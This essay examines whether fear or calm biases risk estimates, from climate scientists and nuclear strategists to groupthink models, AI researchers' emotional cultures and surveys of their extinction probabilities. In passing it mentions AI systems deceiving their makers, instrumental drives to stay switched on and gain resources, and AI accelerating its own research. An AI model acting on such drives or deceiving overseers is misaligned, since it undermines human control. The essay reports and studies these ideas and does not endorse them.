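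Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. If he is right, caution led them to publish milder estimates than they believed. But this is one scientist's impression, and nobody compared the private estimates with the published ones.

Scientists may also be cautious because they fear attack from outsiders. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. A spokesman said NASA would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

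Brysse and colleagues accept that such attacks matter, but think that scientists' own values have the same effect. They point to the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry had anything to lose, yet some geologists seem to have resisted the idea partly because it was so dramatic. However, geologists in particular had reason to distrust theories of sudden catastrophe, because they associated such theories with religious accounts of the Earth's history.

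The climate science blog RealClimate (2019) disagreed, arguing that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, the IPCC authors left out faster ice flow because they couldn't calculate it, and would have left out a reassuring process for the same reason. A study could test this by checking whether climate reports leave out reassuring and alarming processes equally often when both are hard to calculate. RealClimate also noted that the Arctic ozone warning was a failed prediction. The warning was too alarming, so only the caution that followed it supports the theory.

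Climate scientists don't all agree on the norm. Quartz reports that Michael Mann objected to scientists, such as Gavin Schmidt, who focus on the middle of the range of outcomes. Mann thought a scientific response should also give serious weight to the worst outcomes. The evidence on projections comes from measurements, but the explanation based on dispassion is a hypothesis, because nobody measured how the scientists felt when they made their estimates.

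### The language of nuclear strategists

In 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher and feminist scholar, attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy, then spent a year among the strategists at a university centre. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes likeable people who discussed nuclear war without apparent horror. They called dead civilians "collateral damage" and used the word "clean" for bombs that released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation.

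The group enforced this style. When Cohn asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded to them like a soft-headed activist, and the nearest acceptable term, "strategic stability", referred to the balance of weapons. Once she adopted the jargon, she got long, detailed answers, but she found it increasingly hard to express her own concerns.

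She also became less frightened of nuclear war the more conversations she had in the new language, and she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would kill. She thought the language was abstract and described war from the viewpoint of those who would use the weapons, and that mastering it gave her a sense of control. Her calm was therefore closer to not noticing the threat than to equanimity.

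Cohn didn't think blunter words would solve the problem, because the theories themselves were about weapons and not people. In one scenario, each side has single-warhead missiles, and an attacker needs two of its missiles to destroy one of the enemy's. A commentator concluded that the attacker would end up worse off, although the bombs would have fallen only on the other country. The reasoning makes sense if the aim is to have the most missiles left.

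Cohn's account is useful because she arrived frightened and critical, so selection can't explain why she became calmer. Colleen Larkin, a nuclear scholar who read Cohn's article as a student, says in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025) that she also became used to the language and sometimes felt frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from it. But she already knew Cohn's theory, which may have shaped how she interpreted her experience. Gusterson, in *Nuclear Rites*, also found dark humour and "disciplined emotions" among weapons scientists.

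These accounts are good evidence that a professional culture can change how people talk about a danger and how often they imagine it, but not that it changes how probable they think the danger is. Cohn describes how the strategists may have exaggerated the Soviet threat even though they discussed it calmly. They couldn't be sure what the Soviet Union intended, so they planned around what it could do, and then came to assume that it intended the worst. Larkin leaves open whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

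### Shared denial

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" with a 1972 book on disastrous decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. The groups he described felt invulnerable, explained away warnings and pressured dissenters. Bénabou's model shows how a group could share a false belief even if nobody hides an opinion or copies anyone else's.

In the model, everyone working on a project sees the same bad news. They can accept it and stop investing, or deny it and carry on. Denial lets them stay hopeful, but they waste effort on a bad project. Suppose traders at a bank see signs that house prices will fall. If their colleagues ignore the signs and keep buying mortgages, the bank will lose more when prices fall. That makes the news worse for every trader, so each has more to gain from not believing it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

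Denial spreads in this way only if other people's denial is harmful. In a sports team, overconfident players may try harder and improve everyone's prospects. Bad news about the team's chances is then less painful to accept, so teammates have less reason to deny it.

When denial is harmful enough, realism and denial can each sustain themselves in the same group. Let g be the probability that the project is sound, V its value if it is sound, L the loss from carrying on if it isn't, and w the share of each person's outcome that depends on the others. Both states are possible when:

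(1 − g)(V + L) < wL

If g = 0.9, V = 1 and L = 2, the left side is 0.3, so the condition holds when w is above 0.15. People must also care enough about hope to be tempted to deny the news, but not so much that they would deny it whatever their colleagues did. Two groups with the same evidence and the same kind of members could then settle on opposite beliefs.

The model of individual dread from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much a group could add. In that model, a person underestimates the probability of harm by δH/c, where δ is the pain of expecting each unit of harm, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of error. Now suppose that the harm grows with the group's average underestimate, D, because people who underrate a danger take fewer precautions. The harm becomes H₀ + kD, where k is the extra harm per unit of underestimate. If all members are alike, each person's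 underestimate equals the average:

D = δ(H₀ + kD)/c

Solving for D gives:

D = δH₀/(c − δk)

With δH₀ = 0.03 and c = 0.3, an isolated person underestimates the probability by 0.03/0.3 = 0.10. If δk = 0.1, members of a group underestimate it by 0.03/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.15. When the evidence supports 20%, the isolated person believes 10% and the group members believe 5%. If everyone in the group starts with an underestimate of 0.10, the extra harm raises it to about 0.133. This larger underestimate adds more harm, which raises it to about 0.144, and so on towards 0.15.

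The formula works only if δk is smaller than c. Otherwise, each step is at least as large as the last, and the estimate falls until it reaches zero. The result also can't be larger than the probability that the evidence supports. If the group's optimism reduces the harm, k is negative and members underestimate the danger less than they would alone. If the group's beliefs don't affect the harm, k is zero and members underestimate the danger as much as they would alone.

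Bénabou expects collective denial mainly where people share the same fate and can't easily leave the group, and where a project is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster. He includes global warming among the problems that individuals can neither escape nor do much about. He also predicts that denial will spread more from leaders to subordinates than the other way around, because workers usually suffer more from a manager's mistakes, which can put them out of work, than the manager does from theirs.

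Both models have a serious problem when applied to researchers. They assume that people deny a danger more when it would do them more harm, but in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, raising the possible loss did not clearly increase wishful thinking. If this is also true of larger harms, colleagues' denial could make the future worse without making anyone else more likely to deny the danger.

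Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market, and relied on case studies and data from financial crises. Employees of the energy company Enron held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have sold at almost any time before the company collapsed, but most never did. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries.

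People who invest their own money in this way probably believe what they say, rather than just pretending to agree with their bosses. But their investments don't show that they caught the belief from colleagues, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business.

### Shared alarm

The same mechanism doesn't make alarm spread. If my colleagues overestimate a danger, they will probably take more precautions, which makes my future safer. I then have less to dread and less reason to deny the danger, so my estimate rises towards what the evidence supports, but not beyond it. A group becomes too alarmed only if its members have some other motive, such as a career that depends on the danger or a wish to avoid disappointment. Bénabou says his model could describe collective "defensive pessimism" if people disliked disappointment enough,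 but he considers this less realistic.

The history of nuclear fear suggests that shared alarm can also come from images. The historian Spencer Weart argues, according to a Physics Today review of his book, that fear grew dramatically after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 exposed Japanese fishermen to fallout. People who were anxious about nuclear reactors later drew on the same images. This is an interpretation of how the public reacted, and it doesn't show that specialists' estimates changed in the same way.

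### Cause, effect or by-product

A group's shared fear could cause its members' high estimates of risk or result from them, or both could come from something else, such as a generally gloomy view of technology among the people who join. An observer could tell these possibilities apart by seeing what happens when only the feelings or only the evidence changes.

| The shared fear is | If the group becomes calmer without new evidence | If reassuring evidence lowers the estimates |
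|---|---|---|
| A cause of the estimates | Estimates fall | Fear may remain |
| An effect of the estimates | Estimates stay the same | Fear falls |
| A by-product | Estimates stay the same | Fear may remain |

Newcomers can also help show which explanation is right. If selection explains why members are alike, newcomers should resemble existing members when they join and change little afterwards. If the group's fear raises estimates, newcomers should become more afraid after joining, and then raise their estimates without having learned anything new about the hazard. If the evidence raises estimates, newcomers' estimates should rise before their fear does, and outsiders who read the same evidence should raise their estimates too.

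A real group may fit more than one row of the table. In the example of the 200 graduates, each person's estimate caused their fear, while selection produced the difference between the two workplaces. Fear and estimates could also reinforce each other, so an observer would need to measure both several times, starting before people join. Cohn came close to this when she recorded how her fear faded over a year, but she didn't say how likely she thought a nuclear war was at the beginning or end.

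## Fearful and calm cultures among AI researchers

AI researchers have written a lot about how people should feel about AI. Some despair openly, some teach calm as a skill, and some think there is little to fear. They also accuse each other of letting feelings distort their judgement. The evidence is mostly essays, forum posts and interviews. Nobody has yet measured whether any group of AI researchers is driven by fear or by calm, or tested whether such groups judge risks differently.

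### Despair with rules

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to get very capable AI systems to do what people would want. He thought survival was unattainable and proposed that people help humanity "die with dignity" instead. He was serious about everything except the title and a closing remark, though some readers hoped the date made it an April Fool's joke.

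Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds. But the second change adds about 167 times as much probability. The scale therefore gives people with almost no hope a reason to keep working, but equal gains on it don't mean equal numbers of lives saved in expectation. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50% and effort could make the most difference.

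He also wanted the attitude to protect people from wishful thinking. Someone with an unlikely plan may reason that everyone will die if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, it can work in fewer than 1% of possible futures, and the person has stopped preparing for the rest. In terms of the earlier model of dread, he was trying to make hopeful beliefs less comforting so people would have less reason to deceive themselves.

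He also advised against panic. He told people who needed to break down to do so in private, so that the public wouldn't associate the danger with people who couldn't control their emotions. He was equally opposed to lying to keep people calm.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, but found Yudkowsky's framing demotivating and depressing. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player, who should play as if it will come. One critic replied that this works only if you know what your outs are, and that a player who has misjudged how bad the position is would do better to keep making ordinary good moves.

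Another reader said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment, while someone else said its popularity made them feel they were going crazy. These people chose to comment, so we can't tell from them whether despair usually motivates or discourages people.

### Calm as a skill

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, is also extremely pessimistic, but advises people not to let their mood follow the state of the world. In his essay *Detach the Grim-o-Meter*, he argued that feeling grim is useful as a response to local problems, but that people who feel grim in response to the state of the whole world may do so for decades, and the feeling will no longer help them decide what to do today.

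Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. Over 12 years she spoke to at least a hundred people who were starting to take the possibility of superhuman AI seriously, and she guessed that the experience was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer enjoy a day at the beach. Others wondered whether buying a hot cocoa meant that they didn't care about the world.

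Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement organisation Clearer Thinking, argued against constant vigilance in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. He said the body's alarm state prepares a person for drastic action and is unhealthy if it never switches off. Olympic athletes don't train at their limit every day, even if they care only about winning. This is an argument that calm people get more done, and it doesn't show whether they judge risks more accurately.

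Greenberg also explained why cognitive behavioural therapy may not help people who work on extinction risks. In this therapy, anxious people often list the evidence for and against a worry, such as the thought that a friend no longer likes them, and find that the worry was exaggerated. People who work on extinction risks have usually studied the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. They may have to find a way to become calmer without lowering their estimates of the risk.

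Soares seems to be an example of a calm researcher with a high estimate of the risk. He expects a catastrophe, which puts his estimate closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of most calm people, but he still tells people not to be grim about it all the time. We therefore shouldn't assume that a group with high estimates is fearful, or that researchers who teach calm think the danger is small.

### The charge that fear is addictive

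Valentine, a writer who had been through what he called his own "hell" among people worried about AI, went further in late 2022 and argued that many of them were caught in something like an addiction. In his account, a person begins with a painful feeling that may have nothing to do with AI. Thinking about the end of the world distracts them from the feeling without dealing with its cause, so it returns and they turn to the same distraction again.

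The fear can also be enjoyable. Valentine recalled that when he was most absorbed in the danger, even how to deal with rubbish at a workshop seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, described an initial high when she came to believe in extinction risks, because the ideas were interesting and she had found something important to do. Greenberg thought this was common, since people like to feel they have special knowledge about the fate of the world.

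Valentine argued that if your heart is pounding as it would in an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not perceiving your situation accurately. He accepted that the arguments that AI is dangerous might still be perfectly correct.

One reader offered the counterexample of a person locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 possibilities at one a second would take almost 28 hours. Nothing depends on the next few minutes, but the person has good reason to hurry. Another reader replied that a racing heart still wouldn't help the person try the codes. The exchange suggests that people can treat a danger as urgent without being alarmed, but not that everyone who is alarmed has misjudged the danger.

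Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and written a series of essays on replacing fear with better motives, agreed with part of the diagnosis. He thought that decisions driven by deep fear were often counterproductive, and that many people in this community were in an emergency state that harmed their long-term thinking. But he rejected the idea that people must deal with their fear before they can do useful work. He expected that almost all the important work in history had come from people who were still partway through dealing with theirs.

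Other critics complained that the diagnosis could apply to anyone who cared strongly about anything, including a baseball fan. If Valentine could treat a reader's anger as a symptom, nothing the reader said would count against the diagnosis. Several readers said the description didn't fit them at all and they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another said it had once fit them and the advice would have helped them then, but they still thought AI might kill everyone.

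That last reader's case is weak evidence against the view that fear causes high estimates. But the reader gave no probabilities, so the estimate may have fallen a lot along with the fear. One commenter proposed a better test, in which a frightened group and a calm group would work on the same research problem to see which made more progress, but nobody seems to have run it.

### Which arguments spread

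A community could become too alarmed even if its members were calm. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, suggests that the urgency there comes partly from the community's deliberate method of argument. People may also repeat some arguments more than others. Suppose everyone who hears an alarming argument tells two more people, while everyone who hears an equally good reassuring argument tells only one. In the fifth round, 32 people will hear the alarming argument for the first time and only one will hear the reassuring one. The group would end up too worried even if each person weighed what they heard well.

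Status may have a similar effect. One of Valentine's readers described friends who competed over who was most worried, because seeing the danger early made a person look clever. Another reader worried about not being frightened enough, tried to picture the catastrophe to check whether they really believed in it, and felt a calm sadness. If a group treats fear as proof of sincerity, its members have a reason to show fear however likely they think the catastrophe is.

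Valentine returned to the subject in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which suggests that year as a time for worried people to pause and reconsider. His parents had told him that every generation had its own terror about the end of the world. When they were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Such stories are a good reason to be careful about confident, dated predictions, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to remember a correct prediction of it.

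Critics also questioned Valentine's suggestion that early trauma might explain why so many clever people were worried. They asked why trauma would distort people's judgement about AI but not about subjects where they could check their answers. One possible reply is that feelings have more influence where there is less feedback, as the studies of financial analysts and toxicologists suggest, but that would apply equally to the feelings of people who are sure that AI is safe.

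### Optimists and company leaders

Yann LeCun has been the best-known optimist among senior AI researchers. He argues that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human nature onto machines. In his view, humans want to dominate each other because evolution made them that way, and engineers can build intelligent systems without that drive. In 2023 he said that it was premature to debate the danger until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

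Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more technical case in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and can reward or penalise anything it does in training, which is more control than any parent or employer has had over a person. Belrose and Pope concluded that AI systems should be easier to align than people, who mostly learn to behave well anyway. Their critics reply that developers can read the numbers without understanding them.

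The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also made a moral argument for optimism. He argued that AI could prevent many deaths, for example by improving medicine, so more people would die if it were slowed down. If he is right, slowing AI out of fear also leads to deaths, though these are harder to picture than deaths in a catastrophe. But the argument works only if the chance of catastrophe is small enough, which is the point in dispute.

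Some people take the risk seriously without sharing Yudkowsky's despair. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, discussed where he disagrees with "doomers".

Leaders of AI companies tend to use a measured tone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained why he does. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described how AI could improve health, reduce poverty and promote peace, and argued that fear can motivate people but they also need hope. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he described serious dangers but warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. He thought sensational warnings had contributed to a backlash against concern about AI.

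This tone could come from balanced judgement, but it also suits a company that wants to be trusted to build a dangerous technology. By September 2026, leaders sounded more worried. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Such calls are hard to explain as a wish to keep everyone comfortable, though a company may gain if its rivals slow down.

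### The charge that calm is comfortable

People who fear AI accuse calm people of believing what suits them. Yudkowsky wrote that many serious people would say human-level AI was thirty years away, so there was plenty of time. He expected anyone persuaded by this to be happier and more productive. He also predicted that if researchers detected signs that a system was planning to deceive its makers, managers would find reasons to carry on, because the evidence was uncertain and competitors were close behind.

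The simplest version of the charge is that people who build AI systems profit from believing the systems are safe. Andreessen made the reverse charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he described people who worry about AI as a cult and said that some of them were paid to be doomers. His firm invests in AI companies, so the charge of financial bias applies to him too.

Yoshua Bengio's testimony is the most useful because he criticised himself. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work that led to modern AI. He had heard the arguments about catastrophic risk for years, including from students, but didn't take them very seriously. He changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

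Bengio later wrote that he thought he had looked away from the danger partly because researchers want to feel good about their work, and it is painful to conclude that a life's work may help to cause a disaster. He has also said that love for his children and grandchild helped him to face it. In his case, a strong emotion may have weakened a bias towards calm.

His account fits the experiments on motivated reasoning. But he gave it after changing his mind, when it was natural to look for a flaw in his old view. ChatGPT was also new evidence of how fast AI was improving, and could have changed his estimate without changing his feelings. LeCun, who had a similar career and similar reasons to feel good about his work, saw the same evidence and was not persuaded. A wish to protect their life's work may have influenced both men, but it can't explain why they came to disagree.

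Bengio thinks that avoiding a painful thought kept him calm, while Valentine thinks that avoiding a painful feeling kept him frightened. Both may be right about themselves, in which case an observer can't tell from a person's fear or calm alone whether they are avoiding something.

### The mood in 2026

In September 2026, fear inside the AI companies became a major news story. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. He told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened too (*AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, The News International, 2026). Researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing each other and that safety was falling behind (Huo, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). *The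 AI Tipping Point*, a TIME cover story (Perrigo, 2026), described "growing alarm" in the industry.

These reports show that some researchers were frightened enough to say so in public, but not how many. Coxon was describing his former colleagues' feelings as well as his own. The reports appeared within a week of his announcement, so they are partly coverage of one event rather than separate measurements of the field's mood. Some journalists were also alarmed. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026), VandeHei and Allen of Axios called AI underwhelming in daily use and "terrifying in its trajectory". Calm researchers may have had less reason to contact reporters, who may have had less reason to quote them.

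Later that month the Financial Times reported on strain at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to an account in South Korea's Electronic Times (2026), several staff there had taken leave or seen counsellors because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to how quickly AI was improving and spreading.

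Those causes are hard to separate. Someone who tests models late into the night may be exhausted by the hours, frightened by the results, or both, and faster progress makes both worse. The work was already stressful in 2024, when Felix Hill wrote in *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* that the AI boom had brought researchers higher salaries but also "a unique set of stresses". In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a resident at Constellation, an office where people from many AI safety organisations work, reports seeing a fair amount of burnout there.

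### The nearest thing to a measurement

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on extinction risks, animal welfare and similar causes, and he presented the results in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
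| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about their work | 54% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The typical respondent reported six difficulties, and 52% said these harmed their productivity at least moderately. But very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression, so the weak link between ordinary anxiety and judgements of risk probably describes most of them better than the stronger link found in clinical studies.

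People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer Greenberg's survey, and the sample was not limited to AI. The difficulties may also be common among ambitious young researchers in any field. In a Nature survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work, a slightly higher share than in Greenberg's survey.

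Some people in AI safety reply that their field has more money than academia, so similar levels of distress suggest that the subject is harder to bear. Yet many of its jobs are as insecure as academic ones. People often move between fellowships that last only a few months, applying again each time. When an organiser in Australia and New Zealand surveyed 37 people who worked in AI safety or hoped to, the biggest obstacle they reported was the lack of well-paid local jobs. About 83% had negative emotions about their careers at least sometimes, but the examples in the question were low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, and didn't include fear of AI.

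None of this shows how strain affects estimates of risk. Greenberg mainly asked what people found difficult, how badly it affected them and what had helped. Learning whether frightened people give higher estimates would require surveying the same people more than once about their fear of AI, their general stress and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

People's behaviour at work may not reflect how they feel, so anonymous answers would help show whether a group is fearful or calm. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. A visitor to such a meeting might wrongly think that everyone was calm. In a group that admires alarm, if members who doubted the danger kept quiet for the same reason, a visitor could wrongly think that everyone was afraid.

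## Do AI researchers' probability estimates show emotional bias?

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is, or what worries them about AI. None of those described here measured how frightened or calm the respondents were, so they can't directly show whether feelings affected anyone's estimate. They do show how far apart different groups are, and how much of the gap might come from the wording of the question, who answered, or what people know. We can then compare the gaps with fear's usual effect on judgements of risk.

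### How far apart the groups are

The largest collection of probabilities comes from an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Most respondents received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The table compares their answers with those from the 2022 forecasting tournament and from a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and extinction risk who were about to attend the same conference.

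| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |
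| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| General extinction-risk specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The leaders answered a broader question than ordinary researchers did, so their figure, which is five times as high, is not directly comparable. Their question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and some of them also counted outcomes in which people survive but lose control of the future. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant further risk. Even so, the leaders were clearly more worried. Their mean answer was 34%, and their lowest was 5%, the same as the typical answer from published researchers.

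Published researchers also disagree widely among themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the 1,321 answers, in which the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% and the mean was 16.2%. In log-odds, the distance from 5% to 70% is 3.8, about twice the distance from the researchers' median to the leaders'. An explanation based on one group's culture therefore leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

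The specialists in nuclear and biological risks don't work on AI, yet their median estimate was close to that of the AI specialists and about five times that of the superforecasters. Studying disasters for a living may make people readier to imagine them, or people who find disasters plausible may be more likely to go into that work. Either could explain the high estimates without any particular fear of AI.

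### How wording changes the answer

Researchers who were asked how likely "future AI advances" are to cause extinction gave a median of 5%, while those asked about extinction from a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because a failure of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Psychologists have long known that a specific story can seem more probable than the general event that includes it. Losing control of a machine is easier to picture than "future AI advances", and may also be more frightening.

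The medians make the difference look larger than it is, though. People tend to give round numbers, so many answered exactly 5% or 10%, and a small change in who answered can move the median from one to the other. 51% of people gave at least 10% for the narrower question, compared with 47% for the general one. With samples of this size, a four-point difference could easily be chance.

Another change of format had a clearer effect. All the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that can do every task better than people. They put an average of 9% on extremely bad results such as extinction, compared with 16.2% among those who answered the general extinction question directly. They were told to assume that such AI would exist, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. The median was 5% in both formats, so the difference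 came mostly from people with high estimates. These people may have given lower estimates in this format because they had to leave room for good outcomes, or because the question about extinction alone had made them think only of disaster.

Questions about timing showed even larger effects. Half the respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability of existing, and the other half estimated the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The question format carries no information about AI, so by this report's criterion at least one set of answers is biased, though there is no reason to think the bias is emotional.

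The five-outcome question also bears on the affect heuristic. Of the researchers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of these optimists still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% put at least 5% on an extremely good one. If researchers had relied only on a single good or bad feeling about AI, those who expected good results should have given very little probability to terrible ones. Many seem able to take both possibilities seriously, even though their probabilities had to add up to 100%.

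### Worries are not probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a University College London survey, collected in June and July 2024. They asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The survey is sometimes quoted as evidence that researchers aren't really concerned about extinction.

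The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team's main coder accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding these to the 3% would give about 10% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories.

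These results are compatible with the 2023 estimates. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which they can already see happening. Grace and colleagues found the same order of priorities when they asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. For the spread of false information, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose these answers because a scenario is likely, would be disastrous, or both.

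O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their own question allows more varied answers, and the word "worries" makes it sound more like a question about feelings. But they didn't ask how strongly anyone worried, so the coders would put a calm person and a terrified one in the same category if both wrote "human extinction".

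Researchers' worries were correlated with their beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Of those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to worry about hype. Beliefs may cause worries, since someone who thinks AGI will never exist has little reason to fear it. But fear may also lead people to see AGI as inevitable, and we can't tell from the correlation alone which causes which.

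### Knowledge

People who worry about AI risk tend to say that sceptics haven't read the arguments, while sceptics tend to say that worried people don't understand how AI systems work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested both ideas on 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

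People who knew more about instrumental convergence, a safety concept, were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity could statistically account for about 5% of the variation in answers, which happens to be the same share that fear accounts for in the meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues. The most concerned people also knew slightly less about machine learning, so each side's complaint about the other had a little support.

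It is unclear whether reading about AI safety persuades people that the danger is real or whether people who are already worried read more about it. The same problem arises in Grace and colleagues' survey, where people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Discussing a similar result, Grace and colleagues warned that people may think about AI's effects because they are concerned.

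Field also ran a small experiment that comes closer than the surveys to testing the effect of emotion. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated their views before and after. One text was a vivid, emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The texts barely changed anyone's views, and the emotional one had no more effect than the others. Some readers disliked drama, including one who complained that a text had no evidence and only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

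This is mild evidence that a frightening essay doesn't easily change experts' views. But only 87 people completed this part of the survey, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. A simple comparison of two groups that small would detect a fear effect of the usual size only about a third of the time. Field also didn't check whether the emotional text had frightened anyone, and he measured agreement with statements instead of probability estimates.

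### Workplace

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI systems speeding up their own improvement by doing AI research. Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive.

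The interviewees offered several explanations for this difference. Company researchers said they had watched systems improve quickly and had seen earlier doubts proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some people at the companies said that "deep believers" tended to leave academia to join them. Evidence, incentives and selection could each produce this difference, and the interviews can't show how much each contributes.

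The interviews also contain one of the few direct hints of a social emotion. A PhD student said anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said academics felt unable to discuss the subject for fear of losing funding, whereas company leaders encouraged discussion. Fear of ridicule can change the probability a person states in front of colleagues without changing what they believe. Anonymous surveys should reduce this problem, but they can't remove it if people have stopped considering the idea.

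What people say about other groups is not always reliable. Several interviewees said that researchers in China were widely sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Yet in the 2023 survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, twice the figure for those educated in Europe or North America. These findings may be compatible, since the questions differed and many people educated in Asia work elsewhere, but someone who had only the interviews might have expected the group educated in Asia to give the lower estimate.

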